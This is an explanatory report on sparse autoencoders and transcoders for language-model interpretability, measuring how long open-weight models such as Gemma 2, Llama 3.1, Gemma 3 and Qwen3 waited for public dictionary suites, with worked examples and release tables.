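# How long open-weight language models wait for public sparse autoencoder and transcoder suites

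## What are sparse autoencoders, transcoders and feature dictionary suites?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. Researchers use SAEs and a close relative, the transcoder, to study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain step by step how a trained network arrives at its output. One SAE usually covers one place inside one model, so a thorough study needs dozens or hundreds, and the cost of training them has held back research outside industry. Several laboratories have trained large sets and put them online for anyone to use. Until a model has such a set, outsiders can run the model but have to build most of the tools for studying it themselves.

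### What open weights contain

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The weights are a fixed set of numbers, usually billions, that training has adjusted until the model predicts text well. With the weights, a researcher can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network's response to any possible input, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out.

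An open-weight model's weights come with no explanation of what each number does. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) notes that engineers can assess a car from the specifications of its parts, but that they design only the training algorithm for a neural network. That algorithm sets the individual weights, so engineers have no specification to consult for their purpose.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. A stack of layers then updates that vector. In each layer an attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer processes each token's vector on its own. Both sublayers add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in place:

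$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{in}} + \text{Attention}(x_{\text{in}}, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The running vector is called the residual stream, and people usually say that sublayers "read from" it and "write to" it. Because sublayers only add to the stream, its value at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers.

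An activation is the vector that a model computes at one place in the network for one token. This report considers three such places, or sites, in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at the end of the layer. A model with 26 layers, such as the smallest version of Google's Gemma 2, therefore has 78 sites. Anyone with the weights can print the activations at all of them for any sentence, as long lists of decimal numbers.

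### Why single neurons mislead

In language models, a neuron (one unit inside an MLP) rarely stands for just one thing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a one-layer model with 512 neurons and found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition. It assumes that a model represents a feature, meaning a concept such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of activations. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can exploit this. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions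 and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent, the network represented more than two by using directions that were not all at right angles. This causes interference, since an active feature also produces a weak signal for its neighbours. Sparsity limits the interference because neighbours are rarely active together and a nonlinear step can filter out weak signals. A purely linear version of the same network never represented the extra features.

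Real text plausibly has the required sparsity. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the example of a model that needs the concept of relativity to answer a question about Einstein and the concept of eggs to write about omelettes, but rarely needs relativity to write about omelettes. However, Elhage and colleagues warned that it was unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks. In *Llama Scope* (2024), He, Shu and colleagues keep the hypothesis as a useful framework but acknowledge that others have found counterexamples, such as features that do not lie along a single direction.

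Bricken and colleagues tried training models without superposition so that each neuron would respond to a single feature. They gave this up because, even without superposition, a neuron that responds to several features can give a lower loss. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features A, B, C and D are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly but otherwise has to choose among three equally likely tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to choose between two, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. The researchers therefore left the model unchanged and looked for feature directions after training.

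### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ with *n* numbers into a much longer list $f(x)$ with *M* numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ gives the amount of that direction in the sum. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls the learned directions latents and keeps "feature" for the concepts that the model is supposed to represent. Many papers use "feature" for both, but a latent may not match a feature. A trained SAE with its list of latents is a dictionary. The dictionaries in *Gemma Scope* have from about 16,000 to about a million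 latents.

Training adjusts the matrices to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by the coefficient λ. Training uses no predefined list of concepts, so researchers find out what a latent responds to afterwards, by reading the passages of text that activate it most.

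Much of the technical progress since 2023 concerns σ, the function that sets most entries to zero. The first SAEs used the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones, and penalised the sum of the latents' values (the L1 penalty). This penalty grows with the size of the values as well as the number of active latents, so the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly each latent is present. Training can also lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, because halving every value and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of the directions or including it in the penalty.

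Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty altogether. Their TopK function keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, so whoever trains the SAE chooses the sparsity directly. K is then the same for every token, however simple or involved the text. The JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, brought to SAEs, lets the number vary. It gives each latent its own threshold θ:

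$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \ \text{ if } z > \theta, \quad 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here the penalty is the number of active latents. Because this number changes only in whole steps, a small change in the threshold θ usually leaves the loss on a given example unchanged, so the training algorithm gets no gradient for adjusting θ. But the average loss over many examples changes smoothly with θ, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from the values that fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

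### A worked example

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, the biases are zero, and every threshold is 4. The activation is (3.2, 3.9).

The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and gets 3.2, 3.9 and 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 5.04. Only the third value passes the threshold, so the reconstruction is 5.04 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.02, 4.03). Its squared error is about 0.05, which is 0.2% of the activation's squared length of 25.45. The encoder has replaced two numbers with one number and the name of one direction. The reduction is much greater when each activation has thousands of numbers.

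The other functions give different results with the same directions:

| Function | Latent values | Reconstruction | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 3.2, 3.9, 5.04 | (6.22, 7.93) | 25.4 |
| ReLU with a bias of −4 | 0, 0, 1.04 | (0.62, 0.83) | 16.0 |
| TopK with K = 1 | 0, 0, 5.04 | (3.02, 4.03) | 0.05 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 4 | 0, 0, 5.04 | (3.02, 4.03) | 0.05 |

The plain ReLU lets all three latents through and counts the same content twice. Lowering the bias removes the two false positives but shrinks the true one from 5.04 to 1.04. (A trained ReLU SAE would learn weights that soften both faults; the table only shows where they come from.)

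The first two latents together, at 3.2 and 3.9, would reproduce the activation exactly. With a penalty of λ per active latent, using both gives a loss of 2λ, while using the single latent gives 0.05 + λ. The single latent therefore has the lower loss when λ exceeds 0.05. Whether a dictionary describes this activation as two things or one depends partly on the value of λ that a person picked, which is a reason to be cautious about treating latents as the model's own concepts.

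### How researchers score a dictionary

Three measures recur in the literature. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 means no better than guessing the average. Delta loss is the increase in the language model's next-token prediction error when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activation.

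FVU weights all reconstruction errors equally, while delta loss reflects only those that affect the model's predictions, so a dictionary can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, a large error in one sublayer's output may do little harm because that output is a small part of the residual stream, but a modest error in the stream itself passes to every later layer.

None of the three shows whether the latents are meaningful. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide dictionary could have one latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent, but reveal no structure. Separate tests are needed to judge meaning, in which people or other language models try to describe what a latent responds to. Lieberum and colleagues observed in 2024 that the field had no agreed measure of a dictionary's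 quality.

### Transcoders

An SAE on an MLP's output describes the result of the MLP's work and leaves open how the MLP got there. A transcoder has nearly the same design but a different target. It takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S$$

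A transcoder imitates a computation in a wider and sparser form than the original. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) first tested the idea thoroughly in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They found transcoder latents no harder to interpret than SAE latents. In a blind rating of 50 latents of each kind, they could interpret 41 from a transcoder and 38 from an SAE.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) proposes the skip transcoder, a transcoder with an added term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ that maps the input directly to the output through one matrix. Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and a few dozen active latents can reproduce only a small part of a large linear map. The skip term handles the linear part and leaves the rest to the latents. The matrix itself still needs an interpretation, which the paper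 leaves to later work.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) address a different difficulty. A model may build up one feature over several layers, and separate dictionaries then show a string of near-duplicates. In a CLT, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $a^{k}$ for the latents that read at layer *k*, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

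$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\,k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs a separate decoder matrix from each layer to itself and to every later layer. A 26-layer model therefore needs 351 decoder matrices, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs for only the two smallest of the five model sizes covered in *Gemma Scope 2*.

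### Circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a model that together produce some behaviour. MLPs make circuits hard to find with SAEs. A latent before an MLP influences a latent after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the strength of the connection changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence may show that this latent activates a later one, but not whether English surnames would do the same or whether Polish surnames always do.

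If transcoders stand in for the MLPs, the direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one on the same token splits into two factors:

$$\text{contribution} = \underbrace{z}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{(d_{\text{earlier}} \cdot e_{\text{later}})}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

Here *z* is the earlier latent's value, *d* its decoder direction and *e* the later latent's encoder direction. Suppose a transcoder latent has value 5.04 and decoder direction (0.6, 0.8), and a later latent has encoder direction (1, 0). The connection strength, *d* · *e*, is 0.6 on every input, and on this input the earlier latent contributes 5.04 × 0.6, or about 3.02. The connection strength can be informative on its own. For one latent in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Dunefsky and colleagues computed which vocabulary tokens would activate it most, without running any text, and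 got "owsky", "kowski", "chenko" and similar endings.

Attention, which moves information between tokens, is also nonlinear, because the model computes from the residual stream how much each token draws on each earlier one. To remove this nonlinearity, researchers run the prompt once, record the attention patterns and the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its vectors, and hold them all constant. Transcoder latents are then connected only by addition and multiplication by fixed matrices. The links between latents are therefore linear on that prompt, and each latent's input before its threshold is an exact sum of contributions.

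An attribution graph shows those contributions for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use four kinds of node, which represent the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the candidate output tokens, and the errors left by the transcoders' imperfect reconstruction. Each edge's weight is the source node's value multiplied by the strength of the link. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so a pruning step discards the weakest. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. In one example, the model was given the N and had to complete the acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". The graph showed three main paths, which ran from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through latents for putting each word's first letter in the right position, to the output "DAG".

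The word "National" hardly appears in that graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by steering attention, which the method leaves out by design because it holds attention patterns constant. The graph shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. The transcoders might also reach the right output by a different route from the model's own. Researchers can check this by altering a latent's direction in the real model and seeing whether the effects match the graph. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that draws such graphs for popular open-weight models.

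### Suites and partial releases

A suite is a published set of dictionaries that covers every layer of a model, while a partial release covers only one layer or a few. One publication can contain both. For example, Lieberum and colleagues covered all layers and all three sites of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, but only the residual stream at three of the 46 layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

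With a dictionary for a single layer, researchers can list what the model represents at that depth, monitor a particular latent, or amplify one and see how the output changes. The dictionary doesn't show where a latent came from or how later layers use it, so OpenAI described finding features at one point in a model as only one step towards interpreting it. An attribution graph needs latents at both ends of every link, and each layer without a transcoder leaves a nonlinear gap in the chain. When every layer is covered, researchers can also follow a concept from the layer where it first appears and see how it combines with others.

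Suites tend to be large because no single setting is right for every purpose. A broad latent often splits into several specialised ones in wider dictionaries, so publishers offer more than one width, and sometimes several levels of sparsity. The suite for Llama 3.1 8B from He and colleagues has 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, four kinds (SAEs at three sites, plus transcoders) and two widths. The choice of kinds is open to dispute. Paulo and colleagues advise anyone who plans several dictionaries to consider transcoders instead of residual-stream SAEs, because SAEs on neighbouring layers of the stream learn much the same latents, which wastes computing power.

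### The method before the open suites

In 2023 two groups independently showed that SAEs could extract readable latents from small language models. One was Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic; the other published its results as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model until May 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the network, and found latents for specific things like the Golden Gate Bridge and abstract ones like deception. Two weeks later OpenAI announced a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, trained on a single layer five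 sixths of the way through the network.

Outsiders could do little with the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, because a dictionary takes a model's activations as input and only the owner of a proprietary model can compute those. Templeton and colleagues withheld even the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, citing safety and competition. OpenAI released its code and a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, but for GPT-4 it offered only a web page for browsing the latents. Visitors could not enter their own sentences, or change a latent and see how the model's answer changed. Lieberum and colleagues gave this obstacle as one reason for training dictionaries on Gemma 2, whose weights anyone could download.

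## How long after Gemma 2 and Llama 3 did their suites appear?

Google published a suite for Gemma 2 2B on the day it released the model. The suite for Gemma 2 9B came 34 days after its model. A university group in Shanghai trained the suite for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and it came out 96 days after the model. These figures depend on what one counts, and other reasonable choices would change the 96 days to 192 days or to a few weeks.

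### The counting rules

The release-to-suite delay is the number of days from the public release of a model's weights to the public release of its suite's weights. Each model size has its own starting date because a company may release the sizes in a family at different times. Google released Gemma 2 9B and 27B on 27 June 2024, announcing them in a post that LatestLY (2024) quoted the next day. The 2B model followed on 31 July, when Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) announced it in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*.

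Different versions of a model also count separately. Meta (2024) announced Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, and the licence for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024) has a release date of 23 July. Meta treats both as one family in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and both include an 8-billion-parameter model. But their weights differ, so the same sentence produces different activations in each, and a dictionary trained on one may fit the other less well.

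A model's release date can be uncertain by a few days. Epoch AI's *Gemma 2 27B*, an entry in the research group's model database, lists the release date as 24 June, three days before Google's post. The counts here use the developer's date.

The count ends on the day when anyone could download the whole suite. It does not use the file dates on Hugging Face, the website where most open-weight models and dictionaries are stored, because a repository can be private when its owner uploads the files. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* (2024), which holds the residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, has files dated 20 July 2024, eleven days before the model itself was public, so file dates would give a negative delay. Google's *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res* (2024) has a dictionary dated 21 July, which would shorten the delay for the 9B model from 34 days to 24.

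Dates on third-party sites can be further off. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, has "July 2024" next to the Llama suite on its *Llama3.1-8B* page. The suite's paper came out three months later, so the label may refer to the model. Using it as the suite's date would give a delay of at most eight days.

Access through a website or paid service doesn't end the wait, because it can disappear and rarely lets researchers run the experiments they want. The company Goodfire, for example, offered a Llama 3 dictionary through an online interface in 2024 but had retired the interface by February 2026.

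Partial releases are worth listing, but they don't end the wait either, because the wait lasts until outsiders can study a whole model without first training their own dictionaries.

The table shows the effect of changing one rule at a time.

| Counting rule | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the model's weights to the suite's weights (used here) | 0 days | 34 days | 96 days |
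| End at the team's announcement | 0 days | 34 days | 98 days |
| End at the paper | 1 day or more | 35 days or more | 96 days |
| Start at the first release in the family | 34 days | 34 days | 192 days |
| Let a partial release end the count | 0 days | 34 days | a few weeks |

The family rule makes the largest difference. Llama 3.1 came out 96 days after Llama 3, and its suite coincidentally took another 96 days. A group that had started on Llama 3 8B on its release day and worked at the same pace would have finished on the day Meta released Llama 3.1.

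### What Google released for Gemma 2

Lieberum and colleagues announced Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024 and published the paper in August. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries, nearly all from a regular grid. For the 2B model, which has 2.6 billion parameters, the team trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 66,000 latents at all three sites in each of the 26 layers, making 156 dictionaries. For the 9B model, they used widths of about 16,000 and 131,000 at all three sites in each of the 42 layers, making 252. These 408 dictionaries have about 25 million latents in total.

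Outside the grid, the team trained residual-stream dictionaries at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, at every doubling of width from 16,000 to about a million latents. Researchers can use these to see what happens to a latent as the dictionary grows. Three layers of each model also have a dictionary with a million latents.

Lieberum and colleagues also give a much higher total of over 2,000, which counts several versions of each dictionary that differ only in sparsity. These versions let users choose between a shorter description of an activation and a more accurate one, but they cover the same places in the same models, so the lower total is better for comparing suites.

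The coverage is uneven in ways that the word "suite" can hide:

- The transcoders cover only the 2B model, with one set for its MLPs. A researcher who wanted to draw attribution graphs for the 9B model still had to train them.
- The three layers covered in the 27B model are 10, 22 and 34, with dictionaries of only one width. Gemma 2 27B therefore has no suite, and no release-to-suite delay to report.
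- Almost everything is for the pre-trained models, which simply continue a text. For the instruction-tuned 9B model, the version trained to answer users, the team covered the residual stream at three layers.

The largest size did not get dictionaries for every layer until the next generation of models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27B.

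Google controlled both dates for the 2B model and announced the model and the dictionaries in the same post, so the delay of zero doesn't show how quickly the work was done. Releasing the model earlier would have lengthened the delay without changing how long the training took. The 34-day delay for the 9B model also partly reflects scheduling, since Google had uploaded at least some of its dictionaries ten days before the announcement. But it added more files for the 2B model on 31 July, the day of the announcement, so the full set may not have been ready much sooner.

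### What the Fudan group released for Llama 3.1

Llama Scope is the suite for Llama 3.1 8B. He et al., from Fudan University and two other research institutes in Shanghai, published the paper on 27 October 2024, with a link to the weights in the abstract. The announcement is listed under 29 October in the news section of OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, the Fudan team's software package.

The exact day the weights became public is less clear, but the file histories fit the paper's date. On 1 December 2024, Fudan NLP's *Llama3_1-8B-Base-LXTC-8x*, which holds half of the transcoders, contained folders that the team had renamed about a month before. In February 2025, OpenMOSS's *Llama3_1-8B-Base-LXR-8x*, which holds residual-stream dictionaries, contained folders renamed about four months before. Both renamings point to October. The team was still adding small configuration files in early November,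 so some users may have had trouble loading the dictionaries in the first days.

Early Llama users also had fewer tools for loading the SAEs. In November, He and colleagues still described support for Neuronpedia and SAELens, a widely used library for running SAEs, as in progress, so early users had to work with the team's own code. Gemma Scope, however, had a Neuronpedia demo on its first day, and Hugging Face's *Google releases Gemma 2 2B, ShieldGemma and Gemma Scope* directed readers to SAELens. If the count ended when a suite worked in the usual tools, the Llama figure would be longer than 96 days and the Gemma figures would not change.

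Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, four kinds and two widths. The model's activation vectors have 4,096 numbers, and the dictionaries are 8 or 32 times as wide, so each has 32,768 or 131,072 latents. The whole suite has about 21 million latents.

Each combination has only one sparsity level. The team trained with TopK, then replaced the fixed K with a threshold that keeps K latents active on average but lets the number vary by token.

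The two suites are almost the same size for a single model. Gemma 2 9B has 252 dictionaries, not counting versions at different sparsity levels, and Llama 3.1 8B has 256. The main difference is that Google trained each dictionary at several sparsity levels, while the Fudan group trained transcoders for every layer. Two models in these suites had transcoders at every layer, and Llama 3.1 8B was the larger.

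### The partial releases

Several smaller sets for the Llama models came out before and after Llama Scope, and some were much faster.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uploaded *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2* (2024) on 12 July 2024, 85 days after Llama 3. It has SAEs for the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and for the residual stream at the odd-numbered layers from 1 to 29. Four days later EleutherAI added layer 24, which brought the total to 16 of the model's 32 layers. That count overstates how complete the release was, because only the layer 24 SAE had finished training. It was trained on about 8.5 billion tokens, roughly as many as Google used for most of its wider SAEs. The others were early checkpoints, saved after 7,000 training steps. EleutherAI planned to update them as training went on, but about ten months later the repository had no new commits.

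This may not have been the first broad set for Llama 3 8B. The "v2" in its name refers to an earlier set, EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x*, which used a different sample of text and included layer 28, which v2 lacks. If the earlier set covered every layer, Llama 3 8B had a residual-stream suite in less than 85 days. That would not change the figure for Llama 3.1, but it would weaken any claim that outside groups always need about three months.

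EleutherAI moved faster on Llama 3.1 8B. Its *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x*, which covers only the MLPs at layers 23 and 29, had been online for about two months by 27 September 2024, which puts the upload within a few weeks of the model's release. Around September, EleutherAI added *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*, with dictionaries twice as wide for the MLPs and the residual stream at the same two layers. It trained these with a TopK variant that lets users change the number of active latents after training.

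Goodfire, an interpretability company, first gave users access to an SAE and published weights later. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, dated 25 September 2024, announced a chat interface for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, with one SAE on the residual stream at layer 19. Users could turn a latent up or down and see how the replies changed. The company used the older ReLU design because it had concerns about TopK and JumpReLU and thought that investigating them would considerably delay its first preview.

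The preview also gives a practical reason to distinguish single-layer releases from suites. Goodfire found that some latents reliably changed the model's behaviour, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. It suspected that the weak latents belonged to features spread over several layers. A dictionary at layer 19 would capture only part of such a feature, and an intervention there would leave the rest unchanged. Goodfire did not test this explanation, and the natural way to do so would be to train dictionaries at neighbouring layers.

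On 23 December 2024, Goodfire opened an API to a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had released earlier that month. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes the model as, to the company's knowledge, the most capable openly available one with interpretability tools at the time. Goodfire had removed latents that it judged harmful or that never activated, which made up about 30% of the dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% of the one for the 70B model. Safety researchers could request the full versions.

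Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* released the weights 18 days later, on 10 January 2025. The release has one dictionary for each model, at layer 50 of the 70B model and layer 19 of the 8B model. The dictionary for a single layer of a 70B model was therefore public less than six weeks after the model's release, while dictionaries for every layer of an 8B model had taken 96 days.

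Llama Scope had covered the same layer 75 days before Goodfire's 8B dictionary appeared. But He and colleagues trained on the pre-trained model and general text, whereas Goodfire used a million real conversations between people and chatbots. Goodfire had found in its earlier work on Llama 3 that dictionaries trained on a non-chat model or on web text worked less well for chat. It suspected that many of the latents that matter most for a chatbot's behaviour activate on the special tokens that structure a conversation, which ordinary text lacks. A full suite for the pre-trained model can therefore still leave the chat model without a suitable dictionary.

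The table gives the delays for all of these releases except the 70B dictionary, the first EleutherAI set and the wider EleutherAI set.

| Model | Model released | Dictionaries | Released | Delay | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 31 July 2024 | Gemma Scope | 31 July 2024 | 0 days | Suite: 26 layers, three sites, transcoders |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 June 2024 | Gemma Scope | 31 July 2024 | 34 days | Suite: 42 layers, three sites |
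| Gemma 2 27B | 27 June 2024 | Gemma Scope | 31 July 2024 | 34 days | Partial: residual stream, 3 of 46 layers |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 April 2024 | EleutherAI, second version | 12 July 2024 | 85 days | Partial: residual stream, mostly unfinished |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 18 April 2024 | Goodfire preview | 25 September 2024 | 160 days | Partial: one layer, no weights |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 July 2024 | EleutherAI, first set | July or August 2024 | A few weeks | Partial: MLPs at two layers |
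| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 July 2024 | Llama Scope | 27 October 2024 | 96 days | Suite: 32 layers, three sites, transcoders |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 July 2024 | Goodfire | 10 January 2025 | 171 days | Partial: one layer |

### A developer and an outside group

The suites for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are about the same size, but the developer's suite for Gemma had a delay of 34 days and the university's suite for Llama had a delay of 96. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems that a developer works almost three times as fast as a university, because the two delays measure different things.

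He et al. needed Meta's weights to record activations from Llama 3.1 8B, so they can have spent at most 96 days training on that model unless they had early access. Nothing suggests that they did. Google's team had dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B ready to upload before anyone outside the company could download the model, so it had clearly started before the release. It may also have started early on the 9B model, in which case that work took more than 34 days. Google has not given a starting date, so the exact length is unknown.

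The Fudan group may not have spent all of its 96 days on the suite. On 9 October the same team announced a separate paper comparing transformers with Mamba, another kind of language model. The wait also let He and colleagues use results from Gemma Scope, which came out eight days after Llama 3.1. For example, they stored activations in a less precise number format to save memory, citing Google's finding that this made little difference to quality.

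Google had other advantages. It could use text from the same distribution as the training data of the first Gemma models, whereas He and colleagues used SlimPajama, a public collection. Google also used more than a fifth as much computing power on the project as it took to train GPT-3.

EleutherAI's work suggests that access to the weights was not the main obstacle for outside groups. EleutherAI already had code and a text collection from its work on Llama 3, and it covered two layers of Llama 3.1 within weeks. But it did not cover the remaining layers, and most of its broader set for Llama 3 stayed unfinished. There are too few cases to be sure, but outside groups could apparently start quickly, and covering every layer seems to have taken most of the time.

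How much of the delay went into training hardly matters to someone who wants to use a suite. A developer can finish the dictionaries before releasing the model and then publish everything together, as Google did with the 2B model. An outside group can't start training until the model is released, so its delay is at least as long as its training time.

That advantage helps only if the developer uses it. Google left most of its 27B model uncovered, and the Llama 3.1 suite came from outside Meta. The 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, released on the same day as the 8B model, appear to have no public suite, although the 405B model was the strongest open-weight model at the time.

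## How long did later open models wait?

After 2024, some delays became shorter and others longer. Google took about nine months to publish a suite for Gemma 3. Alibaba took about a year for its Qwen3 models, but the same release also covered some Qwen3.5 models that had come out only one to two months earlier. In spring 2026, two independent developers each published dictionaries for every layer of a Gemma 4 model within about six weeks of the model's release. Many other open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 4, still seem to have no suite.

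Most of the model dates below are accurate only to the month, because *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), which list many of them, leave out the day. Each delay measured from such a date is therefore given as a range about 30 days wide.

### Gemma 3

McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google had released the four larger sizes in March, so their delay was between 263 and 293 days. The 270M model came out in August, so its delay was between 110 and 140 days.

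The technical paper's cover date is 16 September 2025, 94 days before the announcement. Perhaps the suite was mostly finished by then and the remaining time went into checking and packaging. But the cover date may instead be the day someone started the document, and there is no sign that outsiders could download the weights in September.

For every layer at every size, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at all three sites as well as transcoders. Both come in two widths (about 16,000 and 262,000 latents) and two sparsity levels, and the transcoders come with and without the skip term. Counting one dictionary per kind, layer and width, as for Llama Scope, gives 496 dictionaries for the 27B model, nearly twice as many as for Llama 3.1 8B, and about 1,500 for all five sizes.

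The instruction-tuned models have the same number of dictionaries as the pre-trained ones. The team made these by training the pre-trained models' dictionaries further on chat data, with user prompts from two public collections and replies generated by the Gemma models. A researcher studying refusals, for example, no longer has to use a dictionary made for a model that was never trained to refuse.

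Four layers of each model, spread from 25% to 85% of the way through the network, have a larger choice of settings, including residual-stream SAEs with a million latents. Each model also has crosscoders, which are dictionaries that cover these four layers together. A crosscoder latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and the later ones, so it can capture a feature that persists through the network.

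Only the 270M and 1B models have cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A CLT for the 27B model, which has 62 layers, would have needed 1,953 decoder matrices. Even without CLTs for the larger models, the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters.

Another suite covered every layer of a Gemma 3 model before Google's did. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* describes residual-stream dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 3 1B and of the two smaller Gemma 2 models. The makers trained them with computing time left over from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and didn't tune the settings aggressively. Most of the known dates on Neuronpedia's list of releases run from newest to oldest, and this set appears below one from September 2025. If that order holds, Gemma 3 1B had a modest suite after at most 213 days, and Google's broader one came at least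 80 days later.

### Qwen3 and Qwen3.5

Alibaba's Qwen team announced Qwen-Scope in a post on 30 April 2026 (Qwen, 2026), and GMT8 Press (2026) reported the release under the same date. The paper, *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), followed in May. Neuronpedia also lists the suite under May 2026, so a wait calculated from that label would be up to a month too long.

The suite covers three Qwen3 models (1.7B, 8B and 30B) and four Qwen3.5 models (2B, 9B, 27B and 35B). The 30B and 35B models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their MLP weights on any one token. Neither Gemma Scope nor Llama Scope had covered a model of that type.

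Each layer of each model has two dictionaries, for a total of 544. In the five dense models, both dictionaries are 16 times as wide as the activation vector, but one has 50 latents active on each token and the other has 100. In the mixture-of-experts models, the second dictionary is also four times as wide as the first.

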